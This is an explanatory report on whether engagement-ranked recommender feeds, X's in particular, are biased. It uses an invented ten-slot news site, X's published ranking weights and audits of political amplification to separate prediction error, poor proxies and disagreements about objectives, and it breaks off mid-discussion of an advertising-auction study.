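# When engagement-maximising recommender systems are called biased for doing what they were built to do

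## How engagement ranking works and what it means to call it biased

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, such as posts in a social feed, articles on a news homepage, songs or job adverts. Its operator, the organisation that runs it, sets its objective, which is the quantity the software is meant to maximise. On most social media platforms, the objective is some form of engagement, which means measurable user actions such as clicking, liking, commenting, sharing and watching.

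Critics often call such systems biased. Some mean that the software makes mistakes, for instance by consistently underrating posts in a minority language. Others mean that it does not account for something they value, such as variety in the news or an editor's judgement of importance, although the operator never built it to do so. The two charges need different evidence and different remedies.

### From candidates to a ranked page

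Operators want advertising revenue, or users who come back next month, and rarely care about clicks for their own sake. But as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, these goals are little help in deciding what to show one person at one moment, because nobody has a good way to measure how showing a single item affects those goals in the long run. Operators do get engagement data for every item shown, so they use engagement as a measurable proxy for their goals. Cunningham (2023) writes in *Ranking by Engagement* that platform leaders care most about long-run retention and would generally sacrifice a good deal of engagement to get it.

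Some substitution of this sort is hard to avoid. A recommender may exist to give people what they like, need or want. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, a study of recommenders and EU law, treats these as three very different concepts. Whichever the developer has in mind, they have to turn it into a task that a computer can carry out on recorded behaviour, usually past clicks or purchases.

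Ranking takes four steps, and the first is gathering candidates. A large platform holds too many posts to score each one for each visit, so a fast, rough filter cuts them down to a few hundred. As X described it in January 2026, its "For You" feed draws candidates from the accounts a user follows and from a global pool of posts that a machine-learning model searches.

A model then estimates how likely the user is to click, like, reply to or otherwise engage with each candidate item. It learns to do this from records of past behaviour. As Narayanan summarises it, the prediction is based on how similar users engaged with similar posts. According to Cunningham, the best predictors in many cases are the user's own past rate of engagement with similar items and other people's rate of engagement with the item itself. More complicated models help mainly when there is little of that history.

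The third step turns several predictions into one number:

score(u, i) = Σₐ wₐ × P(a | u, i)

Here u is the user, i is the item, and a runs over the actions that count. P(a | u, i) is the predicted probability that the user will take action a if the item appears, and wₐ is the weight of that action. The score is the sum, over all the actions, of weight times predicted probability. The model learns the probabilities from data, but people choose the weights, which can strongly affect the ranking. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported that in the working weights X released in August 2026, copying a post's link counted 40 times as much as liking it. In an invented example, a user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 0.05% chance of copying its link; for post B the chances are 5% and 0.2%. With a weight of 1 for a like and 40 for a copied link, A scores 0.10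 + 0.02 = 0.12 and B scores 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13. B ranks higher, though the user is half as likely to like it.

Last, the software sorts the candidates by score and adjusts the order. A feed sorted strictly by score would tend to fill up with one or two favourite posters, so platforms add rules that give places to more posters. Cunningham counts hundreds of such adjustments, including penalties for posts that look like spam or misinformation. Facebook's 2018 formula, which the company called "meaningful social interactions", also adjusted the weighted sum according to how close the user was to the poster. Narayanan reads this as a deliberate departure from maximising engagement. If people simply engaged more with their friends' posts, the model would have learned that without the adjustment.

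Engagement ranking doesn't require accurate predictions about each individual. Narayanan reports that users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and even on TikTok with only a little over 5%. The predictions are accurate in aggregate, and small average differences between kinds of content are enough to determine what users see.

### A news site with ten slots

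A small invented case makes this easier to see. A regional news site has a homepage with 10 slots. On any day it has at least ten celebrity stories and at least ten stories about the local council. Visitors click a celebrity story 6% of the time they see it and a council story 2% of the time, whatever slot it occupies. (On real pages people pay more attention to the top, and separating that effect from real interest is one of the standard technical problems of the field. The example leaves it out.)

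The site counts one action, the click, and gives it a weight of 1. Suppose also that its model predicts perfectly. Every celebrity story scores 0.06 and every council story 0.02. Sorting by score puts celebrity stories in all ten slots, and the page averages 10 × 0.06 = 0.6 clicks per visit. No other selection from these stories would average more clicks, because any council story would replace a celebrity story that visitors are three times as likely to click.

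The news editor looks at the page and says that the algorithm is biased against local politics. Is it?

### Three things "bias" can mean

Whether an engagement-maximising recommender is biased depends on what "biased" means, and the literature uses the word in several senses. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes "algorithmic bias" as shorthand for many problems, which can arise anywhere from the framing of the task to the system's use in the world. A Judicature article on legal practice lists mathematical error, discrepancies in training data, distortions in human thinking and systemic unfairness under the same term. Three senses matter most for judging a recommender.

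In statistics, bias is consistent error in one direction. If the site's model predicted a 1% click rate for council stories when visitors click them 2% of the time, it would be biased against them. It correctly predicts 2%, so the editor's charge of bias is wrong in this sense.

*Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems*, a 1996 workshop report by Friedman, Brok and colleagues, uses another sense of bias. It calls a technology biased if it "systematically and unfairly discriminates" against some individuals or groups in favour of others. One of its examples is computerised punch-card voting, where voters with less education were more likely to misunderstand the system and spoil their ballots. On this definition, a systematic error is a bias only if it also produces an unfair outcome. The editor would therefore need to show which people the ranking disadvantages, because stories themselves have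 no claim to fair treatment. Residents who never hear that the council plans to close their library may have such a claim.

The term "technical bias" comes from the same framework, which Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum set out at length in 1996. They used it to mean unfair discrimination that arises from how designers resolve technical problems, which is too narrow for recommenders. Here it means any systematic error, judged by the system's own objective, that comes from its data, model or code, whether or not it is unfair to anyone. Their category was broader in one respect, because it included attempts to "quantify the qualitative". This report treats much of what goes wrong in those attempts as a problem with the choice of proxy.

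The third sense is the broadest. David Danks and Alex London proposed in 2017 that bias is deviation from a standard. *AI biases as asymmetries* (2025), a review in the journal *Frontiers in Big Data*, argues that this definition includes too much, since a burglary deviates from the standard of lawful behaviour but nobody calls it biased. The review prefers an idea from the philosopher Thomas Kelly, who noticed that typical cases of bias involve standards of symmetry. For example, a fair coin lands heads as often as tails, and a fair referee would give the same decision if the teams swapped shirts. On this account, bias is the violation of a symmetry standard that is relevant in the context. Bias in this sense need not be bad, because any system that correctly represents a lopsided world will be lopsided too, as will any system that prefers some outcomes to others.

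Kelly's idea explains why the editor and the site's engineers can look at the same homepage and disagree in good faith about whether it is biased. The engineers' symmetry is that two stories with the same chance of a click should have the same chance of a slot, whatever they are about, and the homepage fully satisfies it. The editor is perhaps applying a different symmetry, that public affairs and entertainment should get comparable room, which the homepage violates by giving one ten slots and the other none.

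Calling the page biased is therefore an incomplete charge. According to the review, anyone who alleges bias must name the symmetry standard that the system violates, and say whether the violation is undesirable and why. It might be undesirable for three reasons: the system represents something inaccurately, it distributes resources (including attention) unfairly, or it departs from an ideal of how the process should run. Inaccuracy doesn't apply to the news site, and a charge of unfairness would need an argument about residents. The editor probably means something closest to the third reason, but the review adds that the ideal must itself be valid and applicable. It gives the example of a food charity that adopted a rule of ranking requests by severity of need, but put some districts at the bottom regardless. The charity broke its own rule, whereas the news site has broken only the editor's,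 and the dispute is about whether that rule should bind the site.

### Complaints about the objective

In a 2016 TechCrunch article, Kristian Hammond, chief scientist and cofounder of the software company Narrative Science, called this situation "conflicting goals bias". It is one of his five sources of bias in AI; Becker's Hospital Review's *Viewpoint* lists the others as data, interaction, emergent bias and similarity. Hammond's example is a job site that earns money whenever a user clicks on a job description. The software therefore shows people the jobs they are most likely to click, which tend to be jobs that fit their view of themselves. Someone who has never thought of becoming an engineer will seldom see an engineering post, even one that would suit them well.

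The American Genius' *What can we do about bias in AI?* paraphrases the idea as a system with one purpose whose interactions with users push it towards another. That is a little misleading for the job site, because its software was built to collect clicks and consistently does so. The conflict is between that purpose and the one other people think a job site should have, which is to widen its users' prospects, or at least not narrow them.

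It helps to define the complaint by what would fail to answer it. A conflicting-objective complaint is a charge of bias that would remain if the system predicted perfectly and fully achieved its operator's goal. Perfect prediction removes technical bias. The condition about the operator's goal removes a different fault, the poor proxy, where the system does well on the measured objective while the operator's real goal goes unmet. YouTube ran into that one when it ranked videos by click-through rate. Clickbait thumbnails spread across the site, and in 2012 the company changed its target to viewing time. YouTube had reasons of its own to make the change. The owner of the news site, if clicks really are what the owner wants, has no such reason, and the editor's complaint stands all the same. (Working out which fault is present in a real system takes a test of its own.)

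Complaints of this form are older than machine learning. American Airlines ran a flight-reservation system called Sabre, which listed the airline's own flights ahead of those of its rivals. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, 2014) recounts that the airline's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that the preferential display, and the market share it brought, was the competitive reason for creating the system. Sabre worked as intended, but regulators still responded in 1984 with a rule that the sorting method must be known. An operator can defend a system against a charge of malfunction by showing that it does what it was built to do, but this does not settle whether the operator should have built it that way.

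Current writing often presents the complaint as a finding that the system has failed. *When Bias Emerges*, a guide from the Center for Critical Race and Digital Studies, argues that many algorithms fail because their objective is too narrow, "whether that be clicks, views, or some other simple metric". These algorithms may still succeed when measured by clicks. Employment has real cases that resemble Hammond's, though they are not always as clear-cut. *Beyond ideals*, an article on the medical AI industry, cites research by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker in which women saw fewer adverts about careers in science and engineering than men did, although the companies had not set out to target men.

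Economists have a test for bias that makes the role of the objective clear. *Economics, Fairness and Algorithmic Bias* (Cowgill and Tucker, 2019) takes it from Gary Becker's work on discrimination. If an employer is biased against women, the least qualified woman it hires will outperform the least qualified man, because she had to clear a higher bar. An unbiased employer gets the same payoff from both. By this test, the homepage is biased against council stories if those it left off would have produced a higher payoff than the weakest celebrity story it included. If the payoff is clicks, the page passes, because the council stories' click rate is 2% and the celebrity story's is 6%. But the test presupposes agreement on the payoff. An editor who values one visitor reading about the council more than three reading about a celebrity will apply the same test to the same page and find it biased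 against council stories.

Cowgill and Tucker acknowledge the difficulty, writing that the choice of objective may be "highly subjective" and that "disagreements nominally about bias conceal differences about what objective function to use". They mention the reverse only with the words "vice versa", but it deserves more attention. Suppose the news site's model was wrong, and visitors would in fact click council stories 7% of the time. The owner could still tell the editor that the two of them merely want different things from a homepage. That would sound reasonable, but it would hide an ordinary error that was losing the site clicks.

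## Finding out what a recommender is maximising

The owner and the editor of the news site cannot tell whether the software is faulty or they want different things until they know what it maximises. On the invented site, they can read this in one line of code. On a real platform, an outsider has to infer it from published ranking code, internal documents, company statements and outside audits, listed roughly from strongest to weakest evidence. The stronger evidence is mostly harder to get, since anyone can run an audit but only the operator or a leaker can supply the ranking weights.

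Code shows the formula a recommender uses but seldom why its designers chose it. Internal documents can explain why, as leaked memos did for Facebook's 2018 formula. But a memo records what one team thought at one time. Its proposal may never have been implemented, and whoever leaked it chose it from many others.

Company statements are weaker evidence, because they tend to describe a goal, such as showing people interesting posts, rather than the quantity the software computes. They can also mislead even when accurate. *X just open sourced its algorithm* quotes the notes to an earlier release of X's code, which said engineers had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". But some heuristics remained in the code. *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See* describes rules that cut the scores of repeat posters and of accounts the user does not follow,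 and *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed* describes steps that place items in the feed after ranking. Statements that damage the speaker deserve more trust. For example, Robert Crandall had little reason to tell Congress that Sabre's display favoured American Airlines for competitive advantage unless it was true.

### What X has published

Twitter (now X) first released part of its ranking code in March 2023. NYU CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* noted that key parameters and model weights were missing. Robison (2023), in *Elon Musk’s open-source Twitter code is ‘completely dishonest’ and akin to misinformation*, reported critics' complaint that nobody could understand the code without the missing data. The release also showed how little code reveals about purpose. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*,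 point out that it contained flags for whether a user was a Democrat or a Republican and whether Elon Musk, the platform's owner, had written a tweet. They think the flags were probably there for testing, but an engineer would need a party flag either to check that a change did not hurt one party or to hurt that party deliberately.

The release of 13 August 2026 went much further. It included the working weights, the filtering code and the code that trains and runs Phoenix, the model that predicts what each user will do. Antipov lists the main weights:

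| Predicted action | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Ordinary sharing | 2 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 |
| Clicking an external link | 0.2 |
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 |
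| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

Many readers took the last line to mean that one report cancels 468 likes. The next day X's developers added a note saying that each weight multiplies the probability that the particular viewer will take that action. On average, a like is more than a thousand times as likely as a report, so on a typical post the report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds.

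Sorting by score depends only on the ratios between the weights, because doubling all of them would leave the order unchanged. A change in a single weight is therefore easy to misread. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an outside reader's account of the release of early December 2026, reports that the penalty for "not interested" has grown, from −43.2 in August to −55.72. But the weight of a like also rose, from 0.5 to 0.708. Measured in likes, the penalty has fallen since August, from about 86 to 79, although the latest release did raise it from 75. The weight of a copied link has fallen from 40 likes to 28.

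The recommender adjusts the ranking further after computing the weighted sum. According to Antipov, it multiplies the score of each additional post from the same author by a factor that starts at 0.5 and never drops below 0.25. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75, so a score of 0.12 becomes 0.09. It also moves similar posts apart and lifts some new posts from small accounts to around fifteenth or sixteenth place.

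A separate system attaches safety labels for problems such as spam, hate speech or breaches of the "civic integrity" rules, and some labels keep a post out of strangers' recommendations whatever its score. A check for political favouritism should cover these labels as well as the weights, because X could apply them more readily to one side without any change to the formula in the table. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* describes a tool that lets active users download totals of the labels on their own accounts and posts, which could help if enough people on both sides pooled them.

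X withheld a good deal even from its August release. *What's missing*, an anonymous inventory of the release, lists as absent the trained parameters of the live Phoenix model, the advertising auction, some rule files and several severity cutoffs that X blanked out. The parameters matter most here because they determine whose posts are predicted to get replies. The weights show only how much a reply counts, so a skew in those predictions would not appear in the published formula. Small gaps can matter too. Mick found labels for posts that fish for replies, with a note that predicted replies to such posts do not count, but the final switch that would put this into effect is not in the public code.

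It is also unclear whether X runs the code it publishes. In July 2026 Musk promised to invite third parties to check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, reported the same plan and recalled that earlier offers of transparency had fallen short. Without such a check, the published code is a very detailed but unverified company statement. It also goes out of date because platforms often adjust their weights. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* observed this when Twitter changed its file soon after the 2023 release.

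### Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one

Auditors without access to the system can still observe what it does. They usually compare the ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, and uses no predictions. If a kind of post fills 20% of the chronological feed and 30% of the ranked one, the ranking has increased its share by half.

To make the comparison, a platform can keep a random group of users on the chronological feed for years. Outsiders can pay volunteers to switch feeds, or collect both feeds for the same person at the same moment. Milli and colleagues used this last method with 806 Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Each user served as their own control, so differences between people didn't affect the result.

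Suppose the news site's reporters file equal numbers of celebrity and council stories through the day. A chronological homepage would carry five of each, and the ranked one carries ten celebrity stories, so ranking doubles the exposure of celebrity stories and removes council stories altogether. The software does cause this difference, but the auditor would get the same figures if the owner had a grudge against the council and had told the engineers to hide stories about it. The auditor therefore can't use this comparison to determine whether the system was built to maximise clicks or to suppress council news.

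The chronological feed is not a neutral standard either, because it favours whoever posts most often and most recently. On X, it also leaves out everyone the user does not follow. Past ranking still affects it, because people follow accounts they discovered through the ranked feed.

### Is X's ranking politically biased?

People have accused X of bias in both directions. Efstratiou and colleagues mention a Federal Trade Commission investigation into alleged censorship of conservatives, and reports that the platform gives the right outsized reach. Most of the audits find that the right gets more exposure.

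The largest of these studies predates Musk's purchase of Twitter, so he can't have been responsible for the tilt it found. In 2022 Ferenc Huszár and colleagues, a team from Twitter working with academics, reported an experiment that had randomly placed about two million users on a reverse-chronological feed. According to Efstratiou and colleagues, the experiment found that ranking amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones, with no sign that it favoured extreme groups. An article from the Australian university QUT says this held for the mainstream right in six of the seven countries studied. Because users were assigned at random, the ranking almost certainly caused the difference, but the random assignment doesn't explain why. Engagement ranking could have produced the tilt if right-leaning politicians wrote posts that drew more replies and reposts. The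 same pattern in six countries with different parties fits that explanation somewhat better than a plan to help particular candidates.

Efstratiou and colleagues tried to explain why the feed tilted right in early 2023, after Musk had taken over. They reused the paired feeds from Milli and colleagues, matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 left-leaning ones, and counted how many of them saw each account. Ranking increased the reach of right-leaning accounts and reduced that of left-leaning ones. But leaning right made no detectable difference once the researchers added other features of 2,667 accounts to a regression, including how often an account posted agitating material and whether Musk had replied to it or retweeted it. On average, 30% of a right-leaning account's tweets were agitating, against 22% for left-leaning accounts. Musk had interacted with 99 right-leaning accounts,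 when chance would predict about 48.

They conclude that the right gained because of how its accounts behaved, not because of their politics. That is a fair reading of most of the result, but a summary that stopped there would not be neutral.

Left-leaning accounts still lost exposure after all the controls, so part of the gap between the sides remained. Controlling for Musk's attention could also hide deliberate favouritism. Ranking nearly doubled the number of participants who saw Musk's own account, from 94 to 179 of 376. If someone had deliberately boosted Musk and those close to him, the boost would have appeared in the regression as an effect of his attention rather than a political effect.

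For *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in the summer of 2023 without X's cooperation. They randomly assigned US users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed it. Some also used a browser extension that captured the first 100 posts in each feed. Posts in the ranked feed had 13,212 likes on average, compared with 2,781 in the chronological one. Ranking made conservative posts about 20% more common and liberal posts about 3% more common. It reduced posts from news organisations by 58%, and increased posts from political activists by 27% and from entertainment accounts by 22%.

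Switching the ranking on also changed some opinions. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those moved to the ranked one became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Their party identification did not change. Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect, perhaps because people had followed conservative activists they found in the ranked feed and went on seeing their posts. Gauthier and colleagues caution that the people who started on each feed had chosen it themselves, and that the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure.

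Engagement ranking alone would produce much of this. It should favour entertainment and posts that attract likes, and demote news organisations if they write drily. It could also favour conservatives if their posts drew more engagement from the people who saw them, which the experiment did not test. Gauthier and colleagues say that such effects depend on the owner's preferences, but they offer this as a limit on how far their results generalise. Their data do not show Musk or anyone else choosing the tilt. The like counts can't show whether engagement explains the tilt either, because posts collect more likes when the ranking promotes them.

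In August 2026, 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* reported that X serves more "ragebait" to people who call themselves Democrats. The A.V. Club covered the same study under a blunter headline, *X's algorithm effectively ragebaits Democrats*. The study's title, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), points to engagement itself, though the headlines could suggest that X singles Democrats out.

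The researchers used a questionnaire to measure volunteers' values, including tolerance and dominance, and compared them with the posts the volunteers saw and engaged with. *Stanford Study* reports a sample of 715 US users. Stanford University (2026) reports that they were more likely to engage with posts they disagreed with than with more palatable ones, and Stanford HAI's *Your For You Algorithm Disagrees with You* adds that the ranking gives replies particular weight. The system therefore treats an angry reply as a sign of interest and shows the user more posts like the one that prompted it. Ziv Epstein told reporters that this seemed especially true of the Democrats in the study, though 404 Media notes that the exact reason for the difference is unclear.

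The August weights show how this can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking an agreeable post and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. The post scores 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.075. A post that annoys the same user has a 1% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.005 + 0.15 = 0.155, about twice as much. The negative weights can reverse this, but only if the user also objects in a way the system counts, so people who argue with posts but never press "not interested" will keep being shown posts they argue with. In this example, the annoying post would score lower once it raised the chance of the user pressing "not interested" by about 0.19 percentage points.

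Of all these studies, this one comes closest to showing that engagement ranking is enough to explain the results. It does not exclude favouritism, because a hidden boost for right-leaning posts would also show Democrats more material they disagree with and draw more angry replies from them. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found that X's ranked feed amplified right-leaning content for left-leaning users by more than 22%, but reduced left-leaning content for right-leaning users by 17%. If the feed simply showed everyone more from their opponents, right-leaning users should have seen more from the left. Either the two sides engage differently or the ranking depends on more than engagement, and the exposure figures are compatible with both explanations.

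Better evidence of deliberate favouritism would be a rule tied to party or to named accounts, an instruction to engineers, or a sudden jump in one side's reach with no change in user behaviour. None of these studies found such evidence.

### Working backwards from choices to weights

An outsider with no access to the code can also treat the ranking as a set of choices and ask what someone would have to value for those choices to be the best available. A standard decision problem starts with an objective and derives the best policy from it. In *Fairness, equality, and power in algorithmic decision making*, the economist Maximilian Kasy (2020) instead takes the policy as given and asks which objective it implicitly maximises, and which weights on different individuals would make that policy optimal.

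When the news site fills all ten slots with celebrity stories, the editor can infer only that the owner values a click on a council story at no more than three times a click on a celebrity story. Let a celebrity click be worth 1 to the site and a council click be worth v. Each view is then worth 0.06 for a celebrity story and 0.02v for a council story, so the all-celebrity page is the best choice as long as v is no more than 3. An owner who only wants clicks (v = 1) would produce this page. So would one who dislikes council stories and gives them no value (v = 0), and one who thinks a council reader is worth twice as much as a celebrity reader (v = 2).

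Comparing stories with closer click rates narrows the range for v. Suppose 7% of visitors would click a story about the council's plan to close the library. If the site still leaves it out, 0.07v can be no more than 0.06, so v is at most about 0.86. The site is then marking council stories down, which counts against an owner's claim to maximise clicks. If the story does get a slot, v is at least 0.86, which is consistent with maximising clicks but also with valuing council readers twice as much.

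The equivalent test for X would be to check whether left-leaning and right-leaning posts with the same predicted engagement get the same exposure. Outsiders can't yet run it properly, because the predictions come from the parameters that X has withheld.

Some objectives would be indistinguishable even with perfect records of what every user saw. Multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change the ranking, as with X's likes. If two actions always rise and fall together, rankings can't show how much the operator values each one. Kasy's formulas show that a firm maximising profit under a fairness constraint makes the same choices as one that values fairness alongside profit, so its choices alone can't show whether it cares about fairness or is only complying with a rule.

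Prediction errors can also skew a feed. If a hidden rule multiplied the score of every left-leaning post by 0.75, the feed would look exactly the same as if there were no such rule and the model underestimated every probability of engagement with those posts by a quarter. Telling a decision about whom to favour from a modelling error therefore requires comparing the model's predictions with what users actually do.

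## Telling a technical fault from a disagreement about aims

Comparing a model's predictions with visitors' behaviour can reveal an error that may have little to do with the complaint. Suppose the news site's model predicted that visitors would click council stories 1.9% of the time, when they actually click them 2% of the time. The engineers could correct that in an afternoon, and the homepage would still carry ten celebrity stories. To find out what a complaint is about, one has to imagine each possible fault fixed and ask whether the complainant would still object.

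A complaint concerns technical bias if making every prediction accurate would resolve it. If that would not resolve it, but having the system achieve the operator's real goal instead of a proxy would, the proxy is poor. If neither change would resolve it, it is a conflicting-objective complaint.

Neither question can be answered until the complaint is specific. "The algorithm is biased against local politics" is too vague, so suppose the editor says that putting at least two council stories on every visitor's homepage would resolve it. The questions also apply to individual complaints rather than to whole systems, because one recommender can have a faulty model, a poor proxy and critics who want it to do something else altogether. Repairing the model may satisfy one critic but not another.

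### Three versions of the news site

The original homepage had perfect predictions and an owner who wanted only clicks. If we change a few numbers, we get three sites that show the same ten celebrity stories and draw the same complaint from the editor, but the causes differ.

In the first version, visitors would click council stories 7% of the time, but the model predicts 2%. With accurate predictions, council stories would score 0.07 against 0.06 for celebrity stories and take all ten slots. The page would average 0.7 clicks per visit instead of 0.6, so the owner would gain as well as the editor. (The celebrity desk might then have a complaint of its own.)

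To fix this, the engineers have to show some council stories deliberately. The page never carries any now, so it collects no clicks on them, and a million more visits would leave the wrong estimate in place. One slot given to council stories for 1,000 visits should get about 20 clicks if the model is right and about 70 if the true rate is 7%, a difference far too large to be chance. If the model is right, the site will have lost about 40 clicks out of 600 during the trial.

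In the second version, the click predictions are correct, at 6% and 2%, but the owner's real aim is to make money. Each click earns 2 cents in advertising. Readers who click a celebrity story tend to leave the site at once, and one in 500 of them cancels a $20 subscription, an average loss of 4 cents per click. Readers who click council stories don't cancel. Each celebrity click therefore costs the owner a net 2 cents, so the celebrity page, at 0.6 clicks per visit, loses 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 cents per visit. A page of council stories, at 0.2 clicks per visit, would earn 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 cents.

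A more accurate model of clicks would change nothing, because the model already predicts clicks correctly. The owner has to predict something else, such as cancellations, and include it in the score. Council stories would then fill the page and the editor would have no complaint, but this is partly luck. If the site also had ten sports stories that visitors click 5% of the time without cancelling, the owner's best page would be all sport, earning 1 cent per visit. The proxy would still be poor and worth replacing, but the editor would still complain after it was replaced.

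In the third version, the predictions are right, readers are content, and nobody cancels, but council news still goes unseen. (It is hard to tell from clicks whether readers really are content, because clicks can be a poor measure of what people want.) More data would only make the 2% figure more precise.

A better model could help if the 2% is an average over very different people. Suppose a tenth of visitors click council stories 11% of the time and the rest click them 1% of the time. A model that distinguished the two groups would show the first group a page full of council news and everyone else the same celebrity page as before. This would satisfy an editor who only wanted interested readers to find council news, so that complaint was about a technical fault. The editor who wants two council stories on every visitor's homepage would still not get them for nine visitors in ten.

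| Version of the site | Page with perfect click predictions | Page that best serves the owner's real goal | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model underrates council stories | Ten council stories | Ten council stories | Technical bias |
| Celebrity readers cancel | Ten celebrity stories | Ten council stories | Poor proxy |
| Readers are content | Ten celebrity stories | Ten celebrity stories | Conflicting objective |

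### Becker's test and omitted payoffs

Gary Becker's test for bias, which compares the payoff from the weakest choice in each group, fits this scheme closely. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, writes out the condition for hiring, and it carries over to slots on a homepage. Let m(x) be the expected payoff from a story with features x, and d(x) the probability that it gets a slot. The site is failing to maximise its payoff if there are two kinds of story, x and x′, for which

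m(x) > m(x′), d(x) < 1 and d(x′) > 0.

The site sometimes leaves out a story with a higher expected payoff and shows one with a lower expected payoff. If the two kinds of story differ only in the group they belong to, the site is treating one group worse and lowering its own expected payoff by doing so, which is what economists in this tradition mean by bias.

Auditors often have only averages, which can mislead them. Suppose a site shows every story that visitors will click at least 3% of the time. Three celebrity stories qualify, with click rates of 3%, 6% and 9%, and so do three council stories, with rates of 3%, 4% and 5%. The averages are 6% and 4%, which suggests a higher cutoff for celebrity stories, although the cutoff was 3% for both. If a group gets no slots, auditors have no weakest story to measure, which is another reason for the news site to run a trial.

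When the payoff is clicks, Becker's test flags only the site that underrates council stories, because it leaves out a 7% story while showing a 6% one. When the payoff is the owner's money, the test also flags the site whose readers cancel, since showing a council story earns 0.04 cents on average and showing a celebrity story loses 0.12. It doesn't flag the site with contented readers under either payoff. Using the proxy as the payoff in effect tests the first question, and using the operator's goal tests the second.

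Economists call a benefit or cost that the measured objective leaves out an omitted payoff. The cancellations are an example. Cowgill and Tucker cite a real one from medicine, where a commercial algorithm meant to serve patients' health predicted their healthcare costs instead, which led to racial disparities. The term is useful, but we also need to know whose payoff the objective omits. If a hospital wants to treat the sickest patients, software that ranks them by cost is using a poor proxy. The same software may do exactly what an insurer wants if it aims to limit its spending, in which case patients who complain are objecting to that aim.

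Sometimes even the decision-maker doesn't know what to aim for. Cowgill and Tucker ask whether university admissions should maximise academic performance, later employment or alumni donations, and accept that there may be no correct answer apart from people's preferences.

### The friends missing from X

On 13 July 2026 Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, announced a "small tweak" that would make people's posts more visible to their mutuals (accounts that follow each other). *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes him as saying that data on mutuals "was missing from the algo". As a result, friends had appeared less often in replies, which had felt like a battleground full of strangers.

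MediaPost called the fault a "coding glitch" in its headline. That description is fair if the missing data was an input to the model that predicts replies. People presumably reply to friends more readily than to strangers, so a model with no record of users' friends would underestimate the chance of those replies. Accurate predictions would have removed the complaint and also increased engagement on X.

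However, part of the announcement sounds more like a change of aims. Bier also said the change should help clusters form around interests, which many people had asked for. By December, according to Mick, a predicted reply between mutuals was worth 20 points, whereas the August weights gave an ordinary reply 5. Restoring a missing input would raise the predicted probability of such replies without any special weight. The extra weight means X values a reply from a friend more than one from a stranger. It isn't clear whether this weight is related to the July repair.

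It is also unclear exactly what X repaired. Moon (2026), in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, described a boost for replies in friends' comment sections, whereas Hutchinson described a change to the posts that users see. Bier did not explain how the data had gone missing, according to a report quoted in Birchtree's *X is a platform built for combat (they say they’re fixing it)*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Twitter Thoughts For You*, had an AI model count the first 300 items in his feed before and after the change, and the share from accounts he followed rose from 27% to 37%. That is one person's feed, and the share would have risen whether X had repaired an input or raised a weight.

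X could settle the matter by publishing the predicted and actual reply rates for mutuals in the weeks before the repair. Predictions lower than the actual rates would confirm a technical fault, while accurate predictions would mean that X had decided to value mutuals more.

Other complaints about X clearly concern a choice. 404 Media reports that Bier, by then X's former head of product, confirmed that the company had set its ranking to favour replies, though he said it no longer did. Anyone who objected to the angry posts this promoted was objecting to the weights, and better predictions of angry replies would have made the problem worse. The weights were also a poor proxy if the anger eventually drove away users X wanted to keep.

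### Why fewer women saw a science-careers advert

A complaint can be harder to classify when the operator and its customer have different goals. For *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and maths. They ran the same Facebook advert, which read "Information about STEM careers", in 191 countries, and targeted both men and women over 18 in each. The site offered to pay up to 20 cents per click. In 29 countries where fewer than 5,000 people had seen the advert after a week, it raised the offer to at most 60 cents.

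Men saw the advert about 2.53 million times, 28% more than women, who saw it about 1.98 million times. Among people aged 35 to 44, men saw it 45% more than women did.

Women clicked more often than men, 0.167% of the time compared with 0.131%, which counts against the obvious suspicion that the software had learned that women wouldn't click. Women also made up 54% of Facebook's US users, so they weren't scarce there. Lambrecht and Tucker checked whether the software might have learned local prejudice by comparing countries on women's schooling, employment and legal equality. None of their four World Bank measures made a significant difference to the gap, although the measures were missing for many countries.

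They attribute this to price. When someone opens a page, the platform holds an auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person, based on how much each would pay for a click and how likely the person is to click. With a ceiling of 20 cents a click and the click rates above, the careers site would pay up to 26 cents for a thousand views by men and 33 cents for a thousand by women. Suppose its rivals offered 25 cents and 40 cents respectively (both figures are invented). The careers site would win the views by men and lose those by women, even though it would pay more for views by women.

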